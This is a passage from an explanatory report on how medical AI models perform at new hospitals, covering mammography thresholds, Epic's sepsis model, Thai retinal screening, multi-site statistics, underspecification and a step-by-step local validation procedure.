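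The effect of the upgrade became visible at this second threshold. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% when the machines ran the old software and between 24% and 39% when they ran the new. The service upgraded the machines at different times, and the rate for each machine jumped when its software changed. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at the same time. The first human reader's recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout.

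The maker therefore calculated one threshold for each software version. The researchers compared the results on 45,444 mammogram sets, which included 303 cancers that routine screening had found:

| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 0.11 | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 0.27 and 0.43 | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
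| First human reader | – | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds spared about 16,000 women an unnecessary recall but caught 21 fewer of the 303 cancers. The 13% recall rate was still above the British limit of 9%, although that limit applies to two readers working together, which is also how the maker recommends using Mia.

Mia's AUC on the whole collection was 0.95, so a clinic that looked only at the AUC would not have known that Mia would recall half its patients at the original threshold. Because Mia still ranked the women well, a new threshold could fix most of the problem.

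Sharma and Ng (2023) were more favourable about AI from the same company, where Ng works, and found that it had potential as an independent reader across different screening programmes, countries and makes of equipment. The Grampian team had taken its original threshold from an earlier report by the same group. Both findings can be true, since a threshold that suits several sites may still be badly wrong at the next one.

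### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

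With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and about 12% of its alerts were correct.

Many of those correct alerts gave clinicians no new information. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not already received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 40%, roughly 680 patients, were neither flagged nor treated in time.

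Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check a broad group of patients. It said doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, and that each health system has to tune the model for its own users. The company also argued that the hospital might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Jercich quotes the statement in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

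The objection about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen 6 and that Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would then have missed more, and its AUC would still have been 0.63. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. Whether they justify 38 checks each depends on who does the checking and what they would otherwise be doing, which varies between hospitals.

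### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and timed onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of two federal agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

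Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and kept the model, the definition of sepsis and the threshold of 6 fixed. They changed only which of the model's predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
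| Those before the criteria and before any order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs include antibiotics, so a high score may mean only that a doctor already suspects an infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the criteria. A test that includes predictions made after these orders gives the model credit for the doctor's diagnosis. This probably explains much of the fall to 0.47, but not all of it, because the records also contain less information early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

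Definitions of sepsis also differ in which patients they include. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently at nine hospitals in one health system and scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions. Under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, 2.9% of the 198,494 encounters involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 1.2% did and the AUC was 0.94. Under the definition designed for public health surveillance, 2.0% did and the AUC was 0.85.

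Two hospitals can label patients differently even if they use the same definition of sepsis. To count as Sepsis-3 in these records, a patient needs a sign of failing organs and a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose that two hospitals each admit 100 patients with sepsis, and a model flags 80 of them at each. Doctors at the first hospital order cultures and antibiotics for all 100. Doctors at the second overlook 30, so its records include only the 70 most obvious cases, of which the model flagged 66. The model's measured sensitivity is 80% at the first hospital and 94% at the second. The second hospital's result is higher even though its doctors overlook more sepsis, and its records count 14 correct alerts as false alarms.

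An assurance case for a given sensitivity should state how each example is labelled and which predictions count towards that figure. Otherwise, a second hospital could match the first on patients, equipment and disease but still measure a different quantity.

### Thresholds for the second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past records, which the first version did not allow. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, and more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. They worked out the score at which each system would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

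| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. Dutta and colleagues likewise found little or no loss of accuracy in predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, though their AUC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

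The thresholds did not transfer between health systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. This may be partly because fine-tuning gave each health system a slightly different model with its own scale of scores. Wong and colleagues also point to differences between the sites' patients. The model did better where more of the sepsis was already present on arrival, and worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres. An earlier study of the model's first version at nine hospitals found a similar pattern, with worse results where patients had more cancer and other illnesses (Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

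The last row of the table depends on how quickly each hospital's staff draw blood and its laboratory reports the result. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Counting them this way understates the model's performance a little, since no alarm could have given these patients much warning. But a hospital needs the lower figure to know how many of its sepsis cases the alarm will catch.

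The number of alerts per true case also depends on the period counted. Staff would have to evaluate four to eight alerts for each true case over a whole stay, but 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* warns that results calculated per patient can hide this burden.

Staff who receive too many alerts stop reading them. The review *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* quotes a report on one hospital alert that nurses mostly ignored. When nobody responded, the software sent the alert again for the same patient, which added to the number of alerts the nurses received. A test on stored records cannot detect this problem, because nobody has to answer the alerts.

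### When alerts change the records

When clinicians do respond to alerts, effective treatment can make a model appear less accurate by preventing the outcomes it predicted. The invented model described earlier flags 80 of 100 patients who will develop sepsis, and 120 who will not. If doctors act on the alerts and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of the 80, the hospital's new records will contain only 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity will fall from 80% to 67%, and its positive predictive value from 40% to 20%.

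Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how a model's measured performance changes when its alerts lead to treatment. When alerts raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a useful model.

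Their remedy is to estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 40 cases restores the original 80% and 40%. But the estimate requires knowing how well the treatment works in these patients. It also assumes that the analysis has accounted for every confounding factor, which Ansari and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test. The hospital could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure the model's performance on them. This avoids the confounding, but withholding alerts becomes hard to defend once clinicians rely on them.

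Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria for a case. The alert can then help create the label that makes the model's prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which is some reassurance, but the sites had already been using alerts from the old version. The rate could also have stayed steady because prevented cases offset extra labels.

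### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Google has developed a deep learning system that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such a system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test images matched the intended site in country, disease and screening programme, which is a much closer match than most developers achieve. But all the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

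Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses had many patients to see and often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken. They also had to upload them for analysis, so a slow connection could hold up the whole queue.

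Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. According to Beede and colleagues, the nurses varied in how well they could assess the photographs, so the clinics could benefit from automation. The benefit depended partly on what happened to patients whose photographs the system rejected.

Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 patients, that 100 of them have the disease, and that the system has 95% sensitivity and specificity on gradable images. If every image were gradable, the clinic would refer 140 patients to a specialist. Now suppose that a fifth of the images are ungradable, at the same rate in patients with and without the disease. If the clinic refers every patient with an ungradable image, it refers 312 people and finds 96 of the 100 cases. If it sends those patients home, it refers 112 people and finds 76 cases. The system and the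 images are the same under both policies, so a test on gradable images would show 95% sensitivity and specificity in either case.

Google's team followed the field study's approach of examining care as well as accuracy. Its account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes such research as a way to learn how an algorithm could help or inadvertently hinder diagnosis. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger trial, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed data from 7,651 patients. The system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

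The accuracy is good evidence that the system can interpret Thai patients' retinas in working clinics. But regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and a clinic that adopts the system because it has too few specialists may lack that protection. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, notes that the trial left open important questions about the expected benefits, such as whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend referral appointments and whether the system saves human graders' time.

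## What tests at some sites show about the next site

A developer might respond to these failures by testing a model at several hospitals before selling it to another. If the model works at all of them, how well that predicts its performance at the next hospital depends on how many hospitals took part, how much their results varied and how the developer chose them. The number of patients matters much less.

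### Why the site is the unit of sampling

Patients at one hospital share its scanners, staff, referral habits and labelling methods, so a problem that affects one patient often affects many. Testing the model on more of these patients therefore gives no further information about how it will perform at other hospitals.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of images on average across all hospitals, and its accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A developer tests it on m images from each of k hospitals. As an estimate of the average across all hospitals, the result has a variance of

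τ² / k + σ² / (k × m)

where τ is the standard deviation between hospitals and σ² is the average variance between images within a hospital. More images shrink only the second term. With half a million images from each of two hospitals, that term almost vanishes, but the first leaves a standard error of 0.05 / √2, or about 3.5 points. The developer would get the same precision from 72 images if each came from a different, randomly chosen hospital. For this purpose, a million images from two hospitals are a sample of two.

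### The average site and the next site

Suppose five hospitals test a model, and their AUCs have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A statistician can calculate two 95% intervals from these results:

for the mean of all such hospitals: 0.80 ± t × 0.05 × √(1/n)

for one new hospital: 0.80 ± t × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of hospitals, and t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated the standard deviation from so few of them. With five hospitals it is 2.78. The extra 1 in the second formula is there because the new hospital will have its own deviation from the mean. The first interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86 and the second, called a prediction interval, from 0.65 to 0.95. With the same mean and standard deviation but other numbers of hospitals, the intervals are:

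| Hospitals tested | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68–0.92 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 5 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.65–0.95 |
| 10 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 50 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.70–0.90 |

With 50 hospitals, the mean AUC is known to within about 0.01, but the next hospital's AUC could still be 0.10 above or below it. A buyer who sees only the interval for the mean will probably be far too certain about the next hospital's AUC. These formulas assume that AUCs follow a bell curve across hospitals, and they treat chance error in each hospital's result as part of the variation between hospitals, while proper meta-analyses separate the two.

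*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied much more. The prediction interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths that the model predicted.

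A similar calculation applies when each site simply passes or fails, for example by reaching a minimum sensitivity. Suppose ten sites all pass. If a share p of all sites would fail, the chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. Ten passes therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that a quarter of all sites would fail. A developer would need 59 sites without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more.

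### How the sites were chosen

Both calculations assume that the developer drew the test sites at random from all the sites that the claim covers. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* notes that clinical researchers commonly assume a wider population of this kind, and that their conclusions depend on how that population and the sampling relate to the data. Developers rarely sample hospitals at random. They tend to test where they have research partners, digital archives and staff with time to label images, and such hospitals may differ from the rest in ways that affect the model's performance.

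Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The models' AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere. A developer who recruited only cancer centres would have overestimated the models' performance at other hospitals, and recruiting more cancer centres would not have helped. If the ten successful sites in the earlier example were all teaching hospitals, and teaching hospitals made up a fifth of the target class, the other four fifths would be untested. The upper limit on the failure rate for the whole class would then be about 85% instead of 26%.

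Selective reporting also violates the assumption that the tested sites are representative. If AUC across hospitals has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five randomly chosen hospitals will have an AUC of about 0.86 on average. Van Calster and colleagues suspect that journals encourage teams to publish one favourable result by requiring an external validation for every new model. Sites can also be too alike. Ten hospitals owned by one company, with the same scanners and protocols, may provide little more information than one.

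A developer without a random sample has to argue from similarity. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review, says that researchers who generalise about causal mechanisms from small, homogeneous samples need to justify assuming that the mechanisms are stable across populations. The developer of a fracture model could argue that broken bones look much the same everywhere. That is plausible, but the same claim about splints is not, so the argument again depends on having a complete list of the features that matter.

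### Equal on the internal test, different elsewhere

Two models can have the same internal score and perform very differently at a new site, even if a developer trained both on the same data with the same code. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The internal test cannot distinguish between these models, so the developer's choice among them is arbitrary and may depend on the random numbers that set a network's starting values.

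A simple epidemic model has the same problem. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.4 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.3 and D is 10. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 30%.

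D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The networks' AUCs varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but this difference in size would not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the new one.

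The team also built 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye, using data mostly from British people. Many genetic variants usually occur together in clusters, so the team could use different variants to represent the same clusters in each score. The scores were about equally accurate on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more among people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so a score's rank among British people barely predicted its rank among non-British people.

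When a shortcut is strongly tied to the label in the training data, every network trained on those data would probably learn it and fail in the same way. In an underspecified case, one network may work at a new hospital while another with the same training and internal score fails. Results from ten hospitals therefore apply only to the model those hospitals tested. If the developer retrains it, even with the same code and data, an unchanged internal score does not show that the new version will perform as well at those hospitals. A developer can use data from other sites to choose among models with equal internal scores, but those sites can then no longer serve as an independent test.

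### When internal and external accuracy rise together

There is also evidence that internal scores are a good guide to performance elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, on internal and external test sets. On many datasets, models with higher internal scores reliably had higher external scores. When external accuracy was plotted against internal accuracy, on axes that stretched out differences near 0% and 100%, the models lay close to a straight line. The line explained 98% of the variation in external scores for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88% among networks pretrained on other images and 54% among those trained from scratch.

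External accuracy was usually lower than internal accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how this could happen, in which each class forms a cloud of points and the new site moves the clouds closer together, makes them wider, or both. If a model's internal accuracy corresponds to z standard deviations on a bell curve, its external accuracy corresponds to roughly c × z, where c is the same for every model. With c = 0.7, a model with 90% internal accuracy would have about 82% at the new site, and one with 95% would have about 87%. The theory also allows the clouds to move in an additional random direction unrelated to what the models have learned. This assumption does not hold at a new hospital that lacks a shortcut the model relies on.

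These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller's team compared models over a wide range of internal accuracy, while D'Amour's compared models with almost the same internal accuracy. Models with higher internal accuracy can do better at other sites in general, even if two models that both score 95% internally perform very differently there. A developer choosing among several good versions of a product is usually comparing models with similar internal accuracy. Even a perfect correlation between internal and external accuracy would only identify the better model. Finding out whether that model is good enough requires knowing the position of the line that relates the two accuracies, and estimating it takes labelled data from the new site or one very like it.

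The clearest exception in the study by Miller and colleagues was the test on a new hospital. It used Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher internal accuracy on Camelyon17 could mean lower accuracy at the new hospital. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, already trained on these images, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer training slightly raised internal accuracy and reduced accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when the team plotted all ten networks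 together using only the results after ten passes, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. The team also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

Such reversals may be uncommon in published results partly because of the datasets researchers use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a change of dataset would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. They found that internal and external accuracy rise together on most leading benchmarks, which suggests that these benchmarks lack the harmful changes in shortcuts they are supposed to test. The strong correlations are therefore good evidence about the kinds of change researchers have collected, but weaker evidence about a new hospital.

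An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the ranking of models reverses. Suppose one model is right for 93% of a new hospital's ordinary patients and 65% of those with fluid around the lungs, while another is right for 85% and 80%. If a fifth of patients have the fluid, the first model wins overall by 87% to 84%, although it is much worse for that fifth. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched external test sets for such groups and tried to exclude cases that were simply hard to classify. They found some groups in which higher internal accuracy went with lower external accuracy, and a few of these made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at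 one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A search for cases on which good models fail will always find some, so the size of these groups is stronger evidence than their existence.

Model rankings at different hospitals can still be strongly correlated. *CRS-Bench* (2026) compares networks that turn medical images into lists of numbers. Their rankings on two large chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, had a correlation of 0.86. A combined reliability score from other datasets had a correlation of only 0.53 with the MIMIC-CXR ranking. The most useful external evidence seems to come from sites and tasks that closely resemble the new one. Developers can also try to predict accuracy from a new site's unlabelled data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for doing this and found that they fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where a warning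 would be most valuable.

### Whether a model can be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated" in general, because patients differ between places, people measure the same things differently, and both change over time. One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, the death rate after these operations in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUC showed no systematic decline. Van Calster and colleagues add that even good results from tens of varied sites would not guarantee success at the next one.

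According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, people may mistake "validated" for approval, although many models that have undergone some form of validation perform poorly. But a narrower claim can have good support. If 30 randomly chosen hospitals had a mean AUC of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the prediction interval for the next hospital's AUC would be 0.78 to 0.82. A buyer from the same class of hospitals could reasonably rely on that for a while. "Validated" is a poor summary of such a result because it leaves out the class of hospitals, the spread and the date.

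In a 2020 article, *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, Futoma and colleagues argue that broad generalisability is the wrong aim, since a model can be useful in one hospital without working in others. On this view, developers should find out when, where and for whom a model works, and a model that depends on local practice is acceptable if people use it only where that practice holds. An intensive-care study, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, gives this view some support. Simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. The study also found that simpler models transferred better between hospitals, so a hospital need not always choose between a local model and one that works elsewhere.

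Small sites have too few cases for local models. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. The clinic in the wrist example would need at least 5,000 patients for the test alone. A common compromise is to adapt a shared model to each site. Results at other sites are then evidence about the adaptation method, and they can still vary widely. For example, the AUCs of Epic's second sepsis model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after fine-tuning at four health systems. If those four were a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth would run from 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

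Tests at several sites remain the best evidence for a hospital with no results of its own, because only they directly measure how much performance varies between sites. Van Calster and colleagues recommend them for this reason, along with a local test before use. A developer with data from several hospitals can start by training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital.

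A model can fail an external test at an omitted hospital and still be suitable for the hospitals that developed it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared ordinary external tests with tests on external patients matched to those in the development data. Whichever of four hospitals was left out, the ordinary test showed a gap between internal and external performance, which many people would take as a sign of a bad model. The matched comparison gave more mixed results, with larger errors on patients who were less like those in the development data.

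### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for an AI system in medicine can come from a single place. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination.

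Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported that earlier results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, and described the trial as the only randomised one of AI-supported screening to have reported results.

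Randomisation makes this very good evidence about the programme that ran the trial. The two groups of women differed only by chance before screening, so the higher sensitivity is probably due to the AI-supported reading. But the researchers randomised women within a single programme, and one programme's result contains no information about how much programmes differ, so no formula can give a prediction interval for the next programme.

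Other programmes still have some reason to expect a benefit. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, so a programme whose women are older or have denser breasts has little reason to expect a smaller gain. The trial could not test the effect of features that all its participants shared. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that Sweden invites most women every one and a half to two years. Britain invites them every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to cause symptoms, so the Swedish rate of interval cancers would not apply there. The saving in work also came from replacing some double reading, so a programme that already uses one radiologist per examination would save little work this way.

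The effect of using different mammography machines is also uncertain, since a software upgrade in Grampian roughly tripled the number of women that a different AI system would have recalled. Under the Swedish arrangement, scores that were too high would probably send more examinations to two radiologists and reduce the saving. It would be more dangerous if scores were too low, because more cancers would be left to a single reader. Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider AI-supported screening for clinical practice, which is reasonable, most clearly in Sweden. For a programme elsewhere, a second trial with different machines and a longer screening interval would be more informative than one with another 100,000 Swedish women.

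## Local acceptance testing and revalidation of medical AI

A model that has performed well at other hospitals may perform quite differently at the next one. A hospital can reduce this uncertainty through local validation, which means measuring the model's performance on the hospital's own cases before anyone there relies on it, and again while it is in use. This directly checks the fourth premise of the representativeness argument, without requiring a complete list of the features that matter. Repeating the measurement checks the fifth premise, that the context stays as described.

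### The case for testing at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that hospitals should validate a model locally before every deployment and repeat the test regularly. Software companies already monitor their models in use and retrain them when performance drops. Youssef and colleagues also argue that external tests often use whatever datasets are available, and that people then treat good results on one or two of them as proof that a model is safe in general.

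Their argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as the patient's biology. Epic's sepsis model, for example, uses antibiotic orders as an input. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to question how that was possible, because the patients, care and records differ so much. The argument is weaker for models that read only images, although the Grampian mammograms showed that images also depend on local equipment.

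A hospital has no local results when it chooses a product, and tests elsewhere can expose a weak model before the hospital spends months on it. *All models are local* (2023), a longer preprint by the same team, therefore goes too far when it suggests that external validation may not be necessary.

### Cost, small hospitals and shared testing

Many hospitals may be unable to test medical AI locally. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he knew of no American health system capable of the validation needed (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), note that nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that small hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor. They also doubt that thousands of organisations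 should each repeat the same work. They compare this with medical licensing, where state agencies license doctors so hospitals do not have to evaluate every doctor's competence from scratch.

The comparison with doctors is a good reason to divide testing between a central laboratory and each hospital, but not to drop the local test. A central laboratory could test a model once on a large, varied and carefully labelled collection that no small hospital could match. It would not have the small hospital's scanner, patients or reading queue, so a shorter local test would still be useful. In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which includes clinicians and technology companies, has proposed a network of private laboratories for the central testing. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that an industry-heavy coalition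 would entrench the dominant vendors.

Small hospitals can also share a local test. Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* allows for tests that cover anything from a single practice to a regional care system. Pooling makes sense for hospitals with the same scanners, software and working practices, but they should still check each hospital's results. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 14 positive cases each, and a model finds 90% of them at nine hospitals and 50% at the tenth. The pooled sensitivity of 86% looks fine, but it hides the alarming result at the tenth hospital, where the model missed seven cases.

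A new clinic may have no past cases on which to test a model. Youssef and colleagues recommend a pilot phase in this situation, rather than relying on the clinic's patients being similar to those at a hospital where the model works. They say that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and workflows.

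Another objection is that hospitals will test to different standards. One might check 30 positive cases and another 300, and both would call the model locally validated. A shared protocol would help if each hospital also published its number of positive cases and its margin of error.

### A local test, step by step

Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, each of a different patient, and 1% of them show a collapsed lung. The hospital is considering a model that would move those X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. A test could go as follows:

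1. Fix the use and the tolerance. Before seeing any results, the hospital writes down who will use the output and what performance it will accept. Here radiologists will still read every X-ray, and the model must find at least 85% of collapsed lungs while flagging no more than 12% of all X-rays.
2. Check the installation. Technicians confirm that complete images reach the model in the right format, for example without black and white reversed.
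3. Run the model silently. It scores every new X-ray, but nobody treating patients sees the scores.
4. Sample cases, counting each patient once.
5. Obtain reference labels. Two radiologists who have not seen the scores read each sampled X-ray, and a third settles disagreements.
6. Check discrimination (the AUC), calibration, and sensitivity and specificity overall and in subgroups.
7. Set the threshold on part of the sample and measure performance at that threshold on the rest. Using the same cases for both would make the model look better than it is.
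8. Decide whether to accept the model, accept it for a narrower use, adapt it or reject it.
9. Define the triggers for a new test. These should include a new scanner, new software on an old scanner, an update to the model and a change in which patients get an X-ray. The hospital should also set a date for a retest if nothing triggers one sooner.

Several of these steps appear in a draft guide from CHAI (2024), which lists an installation check, local validation and a prospective silent evaluation. The silent run hides the model's output from clinicians because seeing it may lead them to change the treatment and the records, which makes performance hard to measure afterwards. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, describes it as an intermediate step that also tests data integrity and workflow. The hospital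 can see how many images the model rejects and how many scores arrive too late to be useful. If an image showing a collapsed lung is rejected or scored too late, the hospital should count it as missed.

A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the model's flags. Youssef and colleagues say local validation can assess clinical usefulness, but doing so requires a period of real use. A hospital could begin with one shift or one department and measure how quickly radiologists reach the X-rays that show a collapsed lung.

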